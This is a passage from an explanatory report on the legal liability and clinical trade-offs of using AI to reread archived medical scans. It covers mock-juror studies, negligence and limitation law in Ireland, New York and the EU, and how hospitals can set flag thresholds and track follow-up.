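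Each participant read one of five versions of the case. One version left AI out. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were told how often it was wrong or were not. The second experiment, published in Nature Health, used only the brain bleed and had 282 participants.

| Missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025: no AI mentioned | 56.3% |
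| 2025: AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025: AI missed it too, error rate given | about 33% |
| 2025: AI found it | nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read once | 74.7% |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read twice | 52.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the bleed. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". The radiologist got little protection when the AI also missed the bleed. Chance could easily explain the drop from 56% to 50% if the five groups were about equal in size, with roughly 130 people each.

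Error rates had a larger effect. When the AI had also missed the bleed, some participants were told its false omission rate, the share of its "clear" results that are wrong. Support for the patient then fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right until they are told otherwise. A low false omission rate might also suggest that the bleed was hard to see, since a usually reliable program had missed it.

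A radiologist who dismissed an AI flag on an old scan would want the jury to hear what share of flags are wrong, which is usually high when the disease is rare. According to Bernstein, jurors who know that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

### Reading once or twice

In the second experiment, a 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist had read it first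 without AI and then again with it. The difference is 22 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 11 to 33).

In *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Carey compares the 52.9% with 56.3% for a case without AI. The 2026 experiment had no group without AI, and the 56.3% matches the 2025 experiment, so the two groups were recruited at different times. Carey also suggests that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, and participants were not asked for their reasons. They may have seen the second reading as extra care.

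Neither experiment tested an old scan. The radiologist who first read an archived scan had no AI flag to overrule, although jurors might still think less of that radiologist after hearing that software later found the tumour. The radiologist who checks the flag today is closer to the one in the single-read version. A hospital could ask this radiologist to read the scan before seeing the AI's mark, but that would take up much of the time the AI was meant to save. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading new scans twice also takes longer but should reduce liability.

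Real trials also differ from these experiments because a jury hears rival experts and has to reach a verdict together, whereas the participants read a short account online. Most radiology malpractice suits never reach a jury, as Carey points out, although lawyers may settle them with a likely verdict in mind. The AI in the experiments was never wrong when it flagged an abnormality, so the results can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who trusted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a harmful biopsy.

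### Where experts decide instead of jurors

In many countries, medical experts have more influence than jurors over the outcome of a malpractice case. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often settles whether a doctor was careless. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues compared the judgments of 1,202 American adults with those of 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

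When the AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans gave a doctor who accepted the advice an average of 5.45 and a doctor who rejected it 4.74. The German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31, almost the same gap. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups gave similar ratings to a doctor who accepted the advice and one who rejected it.

This suggests that replacing jurors with experts would not remove the AI penalty. It may also be good news for a radiologist who follows a guideline and declines to pursue a tiny nodule flagged by the AI, because the AI's advice then departs from standard care. But choosing a dose is very different from reading a scan, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale.

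### One old scan in the law of negligence

Suppose a man of 58 had a CT scan in March 2021 for suspected kidney stones. The top of the scan showed a 12 mm nodule at the base of one lung, but the radiologist didn't mention it in the report. In January 2027 the hospital's software flags the nodule, and further tests show lung cancer. To win a negligence claim, the man must prove that the person he is suing owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused him harm.

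The first radiologist clearly owed him a duty. Mock jurors in the 2026 experiment were told that this means using "the level of care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists". The hospital's duty is less clear. No court appears to have held that a hospital must search its archive with AI. If a hospital does start searching, a court might apply the common-law principle that someone who takes on a task for another person's protection must do it carefully, but this is untested for archives.

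To prove breach, the man has to show that a competent radiologist would have reported the nodule in 2021, and software's ability to detect it in 2027 does not establish that.

Causation is often harder to prove. In many courts, the man must show that earlier treatment would more likely than not have spared him the harm. If the delay cut his chance of a cure from 80% to 30%, he has a good case. If it cut the chance from 40% to 20%, he would probably have died of the cancer even without the delay, and he may receive no compensation. Some American states, however, compensate patients for a lost chance of a cure.

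In the New York case *Graham v Silvers* (2025), experts disagreed about what an old scan showed. A man sued over a sinus CT from April 2015 that showed a cyst in his upper jaw. In 2018, doctors found an aggressive cancer there and removed much of the jaw and palate. His experts said the cancer had grown from the cyst, and one thought the cyst was probably already an early cancer. The defence experts said the cyst was benign, and one argued that a cancer that aggressive would have spread or killed him by 2018 if it had been present in 2015. The judge left the question for a jury.

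That defence argument becomes stronger as the gap between scan and diagnosis grows. An AI flag wouldn't settle the dispute, because software can mark a benign cyst as suspicious.

For anyone to be liable, the delay must also have harmed the man with the nodule. If his cancer grew so slowly that it would never have troubled him, the missed diagnosis spared him almost six years of treatment and worry, but neither he nor the court could know whether it grew that slowly.

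### The Morrissey judgment

In a case that arose from the CervicalCheck audit, Ireland's Supreme Court considered how careful a competent reader must be. Ruth Morrissey had smear tests in 2009 and 2012, and laboratories reported both as clear. Doctors diagnosed her with cervical cancer in 2014, and an audit then found both results wrong. CervicalCheck had the audit results by 2015, but she learned of them only in 2018, when she asked. She and her husband sued the Health Service Executive (HSE) and two laboratories. In 2019 the High Court awarded them €2,152,508 for the misread slides.

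The High Court judge said a screener needed "absolute confidence" before passing a slide as clear. The HSE worried that courts would extend this test to screening for other diseases and even to treatment decisions, according to *People screening for cancer should not be ‘frightened of the courts’* in The Irish Times.

In March 2020 the Irish Supreme Court upheld the finding of negligence but said that "absolute confidence" was not a legal test. The ordinary test, from the 1989 Dunne case, still applied. Hayes Solicitors' *‘Dunne’ principles remain the appropriate legal test for medical negligence in Ireland* explains that a doctor is negligent if no doctor of similar standing and skill, taking ordinary care, would have made the same error. Following common practice is usually a defence, unless the practice has flaws that should be obvious to anyone who thinks about it.

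The profession therefore sets the standard, and a court learns it from expert witnesses. The experts in this case agreed that a screener who has any doubt must not report a slide as clear. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) notes that screeners in the United Kingdom already worked to this standard, so predictions that it would make screening unworkable were hard to believe.

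The judgment also allows for honest disagreement between screeners. The High Court had found one laboratory, Medlab, negligent for accepting the 2012 slide as adequate to read, but not for failing to spot suspicious material on that slide, because competent screeners could have disagreed about it. The Chief Justice rejected the idea that every error visible in hindsight counts as negligence, as The Irish Times reported in *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed*.

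A radiologist looking for kidney stones is not screening for lung cancer, so an Irish court would want evidence of how carefully competent radiologists check the edge of the lungs on a kidney stone scan. Experts would have hardly any established practice to describe for radiologists who check AI flags on old scans. No court has decided which standard applies, but if one adopted the screeners' rule and expected a recall whenever the radiologist had any doubt, recalls could rise steeply.

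### Who might be liable, and for what

The man with the nodule could have different claims, depending on where things went wrong.

| What went wrong | Most likely defendant | What may be hardest to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 report left out the nodule | First radiologist, or the hospital | That a competent radiologist would have reported it |
| AI flagged it and nobody looked | Hospital that ran the software | That an unchecked flag creates a duty to look |
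| A radiologist confirmed it and nobody told him | Hospital, or a clinician who ignored the message | That an earlier warning would have changed the outcome |
| The nodule was benign and a biopsy injured him | Doctor who advised or performed the biopsy | That a careful doctor would not have done so |

The unchecked flag is the least settled of these cases. A patient's lawyer could say that the hospital had a warning of cancer on its computers and ignored it. The hospital could reply that most flags are wrong, as they were in Ningbo. A court might be less forgiving if the hospital had started the reread without arranging for anyone to check the results.

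Once a radiologist has confirmed a finding, the duty to pass it on is much clearer. In Morrissey, the High Court awarded a further €10,000 in nominal damages against the HSE, less than half a per cent of the main award, for not telling the plaintiff about the audit. She already knew she had cancer when CervicalCheck received the results. The damages could be far larger for a patient whose cancer is still undiagnosed, because not being told could mean losing the chance of a cure.

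A hospital that sends the work to an outside company may still be liable. The Supreme Court held that the HSE was not automatically responsible for the laboratories' negligence, as an employer would be for an employee's. But because the HSE had taken responsibility for the screening programme, it owed women a "non-delegable" duty to ensure that whoever read their slides did so carefully. The court described such duties as exceptional, and it is untested whether one would apply to a hospital that hires a company to reread its archive.

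A clinician who receives a message about an old scan also takes on some of the legal risk. In the AI INFORM trial, more than a third of patients whose clinicians received an alert about coronary calcium had not started or stepped up a cholesterol drug a year later. Some of these patients will have declined and others may not have needed a drug, so the figure isn't evidence of negligence. A clinician who recorded why treatment didn't change would find the decision easier to defend.

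Claims over needless tests are hard for patients to win. If the doctor followed a guideline and explained the risks, usually nobody is legally at fault for a complication. An overdiagnosed patient is even less likely to win, because a pathologist has confirmed the cancer and the patient probably believes the operation saved their life.

### Does a reread restart the clock?

In some places, the time limit for suing starts when the error occurs, so it can run out before the patient knows that anything is wrong. Lavern Wilkinson went to a New York City hospital with chest pain in February 2010. Fuchsberg's *Medical Malpractice* recounts that a radiologist saw a suspicious lump on her lung but that she received no advice or referral. By the time she learned in 2012 that she had terminal cancer, it was too late to sue. New York's ordinary limit was two and a half years from the error, but claims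 against city hospitals had shorter deadlines, according to Marshall Dennehey (2018).

New York changed its law in 2018. Under *Section 214-A*, published by the New York State Senate, a patient can now sue over a missed cancer up to two and a half years after they knew, or should have known, of the error and the injury it caused, but no later than seven years after the error. For most other malpractice claims, which don't have this "discovery rule", the time limit starts at the error itself. Leaving aside exceptions such as continuous treatment for the same condition, the rule would work as follows for a scan misread in March 2021.

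| Disease missed | Patient learns of the error | Last date to sue over the 2021 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | January 2023 | July 2025 |
| Cancer | January 2027 | March 2028 |
| Cancer | April 2028 | March 2028, already past |
| Aortic aneurysm | January 2027 | September 2023, already past |

A letter in January 2027 would therefore give the man with the nodule 14 months to sue before the seven-year cap is reached. If the hospital had missed an aneurysm instead, the letter would give him no new right to sue over the original reading.

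The change in the law doesn't reach far into old archives either, because it covers only claims that arose on or after 31 July 2015. New York Appellate Digest's *Plaintiff Alleged Failure to Diagnose Cancer in 2014* describes a woman who sued over lung cancer allegedly missed on a 2014 CT scan. An appeal court dismissed her case as too late. In *Graham v Silvers*, both the time limit and causation depended on whether the cyst was already cancer in 2015. If it was not, there was no cancer to miss, and the more generous rule did not apply.

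Other American states have different rules. Justia's *Medical Malpractice Lawsuits* explains that many have a discovery rule, but that a "statute of repose" may still end the right to sue after a fixed period, whatever the patient knew. According to testimony to the Maine Legislature, Maine is one of five to seven states with no discovery rule for misdiagnosis. LSU Law Center's *Statute of Limitations* describes a case in a state that had limited discovery rules. A doctor promised to tell a woman if her smear was abnormal, but the office staff filed the abnormal result without showing it to the doctor. Four years later she had cervical cancer, and the court ruled that she was too late to sue.

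In Ireland and England, the time limit for personal injury claims, two years in Ireland and three in England, can also run from when the patient learns of the error. That helps explain how Morrissey could sue in 2018 over a smear from 2009. A letter about an old scan could likewise start the period, unless the patient should have discovered the error sooner.

A reread can also create a new claim. If a radiologist confirms the nodule in 2027 and the hospital doesn't tell the man until 2029, he could argue that this silence was a separate act of negligence with its own time limit. The hospital might then be liable for the two years it added to the delay, even if it is too late to sue over the 2021 report. Courts have yet to apply this reasoning to an AI reread.

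### Stored AI output as evidence

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the images in their archives. In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, and a hospital would struggle to withhold a mark on the patient's own scan. Many states protect records of peer review, in which doctors assess each other's work. A hospital might claim this protection for a separate log of AI flags kept to audit its radiologists. No court appears to have ruled on such a log, and the answer could vary by state.

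The log could also help the hospital by providing evidence of care, for example by showing that a radiologist opened the scan, compared it with a later one and dismissed the flag because the spot had not grown. Deleting the log after a patient has threatened to sue would be dangerous, since courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence.

A hospital that never runs AI can still face an AI finding in a dispute, because the patient's lawyer can ask an expert to run a program on the stored scan. Anyone can already download one such program, RADAR. A judge would have to decide whether a jury should see the result, and the defence would object that the output of 2027 software is weak evidence of what a radiologist should have noticed in 2021. The Bernstein experiments suggest that the result could sway jurors despite that objection.

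### Suing the company that made the software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will make it easier to sue software companies. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules. The cutoff applies to the software, not the scan, so the directive can cover a new program that reads a scan from 2018.

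The directive classes software as a product. A patient must prove that the software was defective, that the patient suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Psychological harm counts as damage only if it is medically recognised, which would exclude a few weeks of distress after a false alarm. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

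Several provisions make it easier to prove that software failed. Once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can rebut this. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

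The company can't reduce its liability to the patient by showing that a radiologist also made a mistake, or exclude it by contract. But a false flag doesn't necessarily make the software defective, especially if the company warns users that most flags are wrong and that a radiologist must check them. If the software misses a tumour on an archived scan, the company can argue that the patient is no worse off, because nobody would otherwise have looked at the scan again. Nobody yet knows how courts will treat these arguments, because the new rules have not begun to apply.

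A hospital that builds its own rereading software may count as a manufacturer if it uses the software in the course of a commercial activity, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A court might have to decide whether that exemption protects a company such as Alibaba when it gives a model away.

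The United States has no equivalent federal law. State courts handle most claims over defective products, and they have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the federal regulator's full approval process. Most radiology AI goes through a lighter clearance process, which gives manufacturers much less protection. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a vendor is liable when its radiology software misses a cancer.

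A company might also defend itself by showing that the hospital used the software on types of scan it was never cleared for. That would strengthen a claim against the hospital, which may also have agreed in its contract to cover the company's losses.

For now, doctors expect to carry much of the risk. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

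### Why fear of lawsuits can lead to too many tests or none

Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the American teleradiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim for every 100,000 examinations, or about one every seven years. A radiologist who checks a flag knows that dismissing it leaves a record that could be used in court. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers who used AI to look for brain aneurysms said that legal concerns made it hard not to follow up what the AI had marked. They also warned that false flags could lead to invasive tests, which can cause complications.

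The law gives radiologists a reason to refer too many patients. Suppose 1,000 flags include 17 cancers, the rate in Ningbo. A radiologist who refers all 1,000 patients can't be accused of dismissing any of the 17, but the other 983 have tests they didn't need. Few of them would be injured seriously enough to justify a lawsuit, and most would struggle to show that the referral was negligent.

A hospital's managers may instead decide not to reread anything. As long as no court requires a search, this avoids liability for ignoring an AI flag or forgetting to send a patient a letter. One of the NHS hospitals that planned to look for spine fractures withdrew after questions that included who would cover its legal risk.

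That position may become less safe. If rereading for a particular disease became normal practice, a hospital that had never done it would have to explain why. Under the Dunne test, a hospital that followed common practice could still lose if that practice had obvious flaws.

vRad reduces the problem by running AI soon after a radiologist signs a report. If the report and the software disagree, a second radiologist reviews the scan and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. The company concentrates on five emergencies that are costly to miss, including brain bleeds and lung clots. The patient can still benefit from a correction at that stage, and the hospital doesn't have to explain years of silence.

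## Comparing the cases: how to flag scans without causing needless follow-up

A hospital that searches old scans will have to explain a delay, but it can choose which patients to contact and which tests to offer them. The table compares ten programmes and studies in which people rechecked scans or smear slides, or checked new ones more closely than usual.

| Case | Finding sought | Age of scan | Who checked | Who was told | Follow-up | Benefit shown |
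|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (no AI) | Thyroid cancer | New | Clinic doctor | Patient | Biopsies, then surgery for most patients with cancer | Death rate nearly flat |
| UK Biobank, full review (no AI) | Anything potentially serious | New | Radiologist | Participant and GP | 179 letters per 1,000 people | 21 serious diagnoses; effect on health unknown |
| Massachusetts mammograms | Missed breast cancer | Years | Two radiologists | Nobody | None | None; all the cancers were already known |
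| MASAI | Breast cancer | New | One or two radiologists | Women screened | 1,110 recalls among 53,043 women | 29% more cancers found; effect on deaths unknown |
| NOTIFY-1 | Coronary calcium | Up to several years | Radiologist | Patient and clinician | 13 more per 100 had heart tests | 44 more per 100 had a statin prescription |
| AI INFORM | Coronary calcium | Under three years | Not reported | Clinician | No measured rise in imaging | 44 more per 100 had treatment started or stepped up |
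| Ningbo | Pancreatic cancer | Days | Pancreatic specialists | Patients needing follow-up | About 300 people from 180,000 scans | About 24 cancers; effect on deaths unknown |
| European chest X-rays | Lung cancer | Days to weeks | Radiologists and an outside panel | Patients needing follow-up | 4,288 people selected | 209 cancers; no comparison group |
| Kerry (no AI) | Any missed disease | One month to two years | Radiologists, then a group of doctors | Patients and GPs | 422 people selected for recall | Three delayed cancers first found by rereading |
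| CervicalCheck audit (no AI) | Missed cell changes | Years | One to three laboratories | Doctors first, many women much later | Distress and lawsuits | None for the women's treatment |

None of the ten cases has shown that the extra reading helps people live longer. NOTIFY-1 and AI INFORM are the only two in which AI read old scans and someone then told a patient or clinician what it found. Treatment was the main outcome in both trials, and neither has followed enough patients to show an effect on heart attacks.

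The share of people who turned out to need care varied widely. In MASAI, 30% of the women recalled had cancer. In Kerry, 14% of the patients selected for recall needed follow-up, and in UK Biobank, 12% of the people who received letters had serious disease. The share with cancer was 8% in Ningbo and 5% in the European study. The outcomes measured are too different to rank the cases strictly, but MASAI's high figure is not surprising, because its radiologists were looking for one fairly common disease and overruled most of the AI's warnings.

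In South Korea, thyroid cancer screening led to harm even when the diagnosis was accurate. According to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, the number of patients with lasting complications from thyroid surgery equalled 14–20% of new cases each year. By contrast, finding coronary calcium mostly led to a daily tablet, which a patient can stop taking.

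### Choose the finding, then the scans

A hospital should search for a disease only if early treatment helps. Coronary calcium meets this condition fairly well, while small thyroid nodules don't. Davenport gives another example of a poor target, the slightly irregular kidney cysts called Bosniak IIF. Fewer than about 5% of these cysts are cancer, and those cancers rarely cause harm. A hospital using a general CT model could switch off such findings before running the model on any scans.

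How old a scan can be and still be useful depends on the disease. Davenport estimates that a pancreatic cancer is both visible and removable for less than a year, whereas a small pancreatic cyst can look much the same for 20 years. A scan taken at a random moment in those 20 years is at least 20 times as likely to show a given cyst as a given cancer at that stage. A search for pancreatic cancer should probably go back only a few months. Calcium persists, so trials can accept older scans. The planned NOTIFY trial would go back five years, and HEARTWISE two.

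Next, the hospital should remove people who can't benefit. NOTIFY-1 researchers excluded more than half of the AI-flagged patients before a radiologist checked the rest. The trial record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists further exclusions for the planned NOTIFY trial, including dementia that interferes with taking medication, a life expectancy under two years and any dedicated heart scan since the original CT. HEARTWISE also excludes people in hospice care, according to UCLA. If the hospital can search its records automatically, it should remove these people before running the AI, so that nobody spends time on flags for patients who have died.

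In the earlier example, an archive holds 100,000 scans, one per person, and 200 of those people have an undiagnosed disease. Suppose the disease grows slowly, treatment helps, and the hospital excludes the 30% of scans that are older than its limit. Records then rule out a fifth of the remaining people, who have died, are too ill for follow-up or have since had a test that settled the question. That leaves 56,000 people, of whom 112 have the disease if it is equally common in every group.

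### Set the threshold from the work it creates

The AI gives each scan a score, and the hospital decides how high a score counts as a flag. It should first work out how many flags its staff can check and how many patients its clinics can see. If $D$ people have the disease, $H$ don't, and staff can check $C$ flags, the threshold has to satisfy

$$D \times \text{sensitivity} + H \times (1-\text{specificity}) \le C$$

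Here $D$ is 112 and $H$ is 55,888. Suppose $C$ is 400. At 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the AI would produce about 660 flags, which is too many. Raising the specificity to 99.5% would lower the sensitivity to about 85%, assuming the scores of people with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width. The total would then fall to about 374 flags. The stricter threshold would halve the false flags and miss six more people with the disease.

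A hospital won't know $D$ in advance, and published figures may be a poor guide. *Prevalence and clinical implications of coronary artery calcium scoring* combined studies in which the share of chest CTs showing calcium ranged from 3% to 100%. Running the AI on a random sample of the hospital's own scans would give a better estimate of the workload. Kerry's experience suggests that the hospital should follow the sampled scans through to recall, because most of Kerry's recalls came after the rereading was nearly complete.

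A higher cut-off doesn't always make flags more accurate. *Digital health innovation and artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* describes tests of a calcium-scoring program at several American and Latin American sites. The program was right 87–100% of the time when it reported any calcium, and 86–93% of the time when it reported a score of 100 or more. The reason to use the higher cut-off is that patients who score 100 or more have more to gain from a statin.

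### Check the flag and look for a newer scan

A radiologist should confirm each flag before anyone contacts the patient. Ron Blankstein, who leads AI INFORM, told Hall that someone still has to check what the AI marked as calcium. In a separate study of 5,468 chest CTs, the software and radiologists agreed 91.4% of the time on whether the calcium score was above 100. That is good agreement, but at that rate they would still disagree on hundreds of scans in a set of that size.

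The radiologist also needs to know the patient's background. UK Biobank gave its radiologists each participant's age, smoking status, medical history and medications, according to Gibson and colleagues. Davenport wants hospital software to show radiologists the risk factors relevant to an unexpected finding, since the request for a scan usually gives only the reason for it.

Suppose the radiologist confirms 90% of the correct flags and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones. The 20% is close to what happened in Ningbo, where doctors dismissed about four in five flags. The 90% may be too high, because the radiologists who reviewed the Norwegian mammograms classed 37 of 93 correctly marked scans as normal.

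The hospital should then look for a newer scan of the same body part. Suppose half of the remaining patients have one, and comparing the scans clears three-quarters of the false alarms in this group but also wrongly clears one in 20 true cases.

| Stage | People remaining | With the disease | True cases lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 100,000 | 200 | |
| Scans within the age limit | 70,000 | 140 | 60 |
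| Record check | 56,000 | 112 | 28 |
| AI flag | 374 | 95 | 17 |
| Radiologist confirms | 142 | 86 | 9 |
| Newer scan checked | 119 | 84 | 2 |

The hospital would contact 119 people, and 84 of them (71%) would have the disease. If it instead ran the AI on every scan at 99% specificity and wrote to everyone flagged, it would contact 1,178 people, of whom 180 (15%) would have the disease. The filters remove nearly 97% of the false alarms but leave 96 more people with the disease uncontacted.

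The record check removes 28 people, but most of them had died, were too ill to benefit or already had an answer. The limit on scan age matters more because it removes 60 people, some of whom could have benefited. A hospital with spare capacity might therefore do better to accept slightly older scans than to lower the AI's threshold.

The results also depend on how often the radiologist agrees with the AI. At the Norwegian rate, about 60%, the radiologist would confirm only 57 of the 95 correct flags, and the hospital would contact about 56 people with the disease instead of 84.

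The 71% also doesn't measure how many people benefit, because some of the 84 may be overdiagnosed. The main protection against overdiagnosis is choosing to look for a disease that is seldom harmless, although a newer scan that shows no growth can sometimes help.

### Say what happens next, and what doesn't

UK Biobank wrote to people whose scans had shown a potentially serious abnormality and advised them to see their GP. Nine in ten of those with follow-up information then had tests, referrals or treatment. A GP who receives such a letter must decide the next step alone, and another scan is an easy choice.

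The calcium trials gave clinicians more guidance. NOTIFY-1 sent guideline advice on statins, and AI INFORM's message recommended preventive treatment, according to the trial record on Syfrah. Heart tests still increased in NOTIFY-1, where patients also received a picture of their calcium.

A message about calcium could add that patients without symptoms don't need a heart scan or a stress test, but anyone with chest pain should see a doctor promptly. British professional societies already give doctors similar advice. Neither trial examined whether including such a sentence reduces testing, but it would be easy to include and study.

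A message about a possible tumour should include the name of the test, a date for it and a person to call. Patients prefer to hear about incidental findings face to face, according to *The FIND Program* (Zaki-Metias, MacLean and colleagues, 2023). Meeting 1,178 people in person would be impractical, but meeting 119 might be possible.

### Track each patient to the end

Trinity Health, a hospital group in Michigan, began tracking lung findings in 2014, after discovering that 14 patients in one year had advanced lung cancer and had not received recommended follow-up of a nodule. The FIND programme extends this tracking to other findings. Its software searches radiology reports for phrases such as "further assess" and extracts the finding, the recommended test and the deadline. When a test is four weeks overdue, the programme reminds the patient's doctor. At eight weeks, it reminds the doctor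 again and sends the patient a letter with a nurse's contact details.

Zaki-Metias and colleagues compared 1,000 patients scanned before the programme reached one hospital with 1,000 scanned afterwards.

| | Before FIND | After FIND |
|---|---|---|
| Findings for which the radiologist recommended follow-up | 52 of 69 (75%) | 67 of 70 (96%) |
| Recommended follow-up completed | 16 of 52 (31%) | 34 of 67 (51%) |
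| Completed after an emergency department scan | 5 of 26 (19%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Followed-up findings that were malignant, suspicious or otherwise significant | 7 of 21 (33%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |

More patients had follow-up and the share of them with significant findings stayed the same, so the number of significant findings rose from seven to 12. The extra tests seem to have been about as productive as the earlier ones. Zaki-Metias and colleagues, however, conclude from the last row that better follow-up did not directly lead to detecting more cancers or possible cancers.

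The numbers are small, and the study wasn't randomised. The "before" period ended in January 2020 and the "after" period began that September, so the pandemic may have affected the results. Some patients may also have had their follow-up at another hospital.

In the worked example, better tracking that raised follow-up completion from 31% to 51%, the rates in FIND, would lead to more diagnoses than a small change in the AI's threshold. Of the 84 people with the disease, 43 would be diagnosed instead of 26. Lowering the AI's specificity to 99% would add only about five people with the disease to the contact list. With better tracking, though, about 18 of the 35 people with false alarms would have a needless test, instead of 11.

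Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has a similar system, described in Medical Xpress' *Using AI to solve one of health care's most enduring problems* (2022). When a report recommends follow-up for a lung finding, the doctor who ordered the scan gets an alert in the patient's record, and a second one if nobody arranges the follow-up test. Patients get a notice through an online portal, and nurses contact those who have no Northwestern doctor or don't use the portal.

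Both systems read reports, so neither would detect a tumour that the radiologist left out. They could still track findings from an archive search if a radiologist confirmed each one and added a note to the report with the recommended test and deadline. Staff should also record why they closed each case. FIND's reasons include surgery, evidence that the finding is stable, and a decision by the patient or doctor not to pursue it.

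### Language models that apply the guidelines

Language models could take over some of this work. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (Park, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models could pick out the incidental lesions in 400 reports that needed follow-up. The best single model had an F1 score of 0.79, and a majority vote among the top systems scored 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged lesions that are right with the share of relevant lesions found, and its maximum is 1. Agreement between two trainee doctors was 0.76.

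The models may perform worse in routine use, because the researchers selected reports likely to contain incidental lesions. Of the 160 reports that both doctors read, 73% had at least one. Most ordinary reports have none, which gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm.

It is harder to decide from the scan itself what to do about a lesion. In *INFORM-CT*, Tankel, Mazor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn American College of Radiology guidelines into decision trees. Another model then wrote a program to follow each tree. Each program uses imaging software to find a lesion, measure its size and brightness, and assess its appearance, and then gives a recommendation.

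| Organ | Scans | INFORM-CT correct | Merlin alone correct | Random choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 168 | 63% | 13% | 10% |
| Kidney | 98 | 60% | 49% | 17% |
| Pancreas | 188 | 41% | 11% | 7% |

INFORM-CT did better than Merlin, an imaging model, but gave the wrong recommendation for about four in ten liver scans and six in ten pancreas scans. The answers used for scoring are also uncertain, because a language model derived them from the radiologists' reports.

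Tankel and colleagues used language models from 2024. Current ones would probably write better programs, but that wouldn't fix errors by the software that finds and measures the lesion. The guidelines are also written for recent scans. If one recommends a repeat CT after six months and the original is four years old, a doctor has to work out what the advice means now. For now, a hospital could use such a system to draft a recommendation for the radiologist to correct, but not to send messages by itself.

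### Decide what to store and when to stop

Before the AI reads the first scan, the hospital should decide who can see flags that a radiologist has rejected and how long to keep them. It should also keep a secure way to identify each patient, even if the project starts as research.

The hospital also needs a rule for stopping. In the worked example, it expects about 21 of the first 30 people contacted to have the disease. If that expectation is right, the probability that fewer than 15 have it is under 1%. If fewer than 15 do, the hospital should pause to find out whether the problem lies in the AI, the radiologist's check or the assumptions. It should also pause if patients are waiting too long for tests, or if a patient is seriously injured during follow-up for a false alarm.

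Someone outside the project should have the authority to enforce the rule, because staff who have spent a year preparing a search will want to finish it.

### The Groningen proposal: hide incidental findings

Radiologists at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands have proposed using AI for the opposite purpose. In *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?* (Kwee, Yakar and colleagues, 2023), software would black out organs unrelated to the doctor's question before the radiologist sees the scan. The hospital would keep the full scan in case somebody needs it later. The paper compares this with a blood sample, which a laboratory could test for hundreds of substances but tests only for those the doctor requests.

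A small test suggests the method is feasible. Kwee, Roest and colleagues (2023), in *A new medical imaging postprocessing and interpretation concept*, used software to remove the liver, pancreas, lungs, bones and several other organs from the CT scans of 27 patients with suspected kidney stones. The software completely hid 28 of 32 incidental findings. In one patient, it also obscured part of the tube between the kidney and the bladder because it misclassified hardened plaque in a nearby artery as bone. Stones can lodge in that tube, so such an error could hide a stone the scan was meant to find.

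Kwee and colleagues expect doctors to write clearer requests and radiologists to work faster. They also suggest charging for each organ a doctor wants examined. But they accept that the method won't suit every scan. For example, pneumonia at the base of the lungs can cause pain similar to that of appendicitis, so a radiologist needs to see the lungs when a doctor suspects appendicitis.

Most patients want radiologists to report every finding, and a radiologist who examines only part of a scan departs from the current standard of care. Kwee and colleagues think courts would accept the practice only if a very large study showed a benefit. They suggest letting patients choose, but some would still be harmed. For example, if a man scanned for kidney stones had an early lung cancer at the edge of the image, the software would black it out.

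The proposal would also leave the hospital with scans on which nobody had examined most of the organs, so a later AI search would find more missed disease than it would today. Patients might then ask why the hospital had hidden the disease from its own radiologists.

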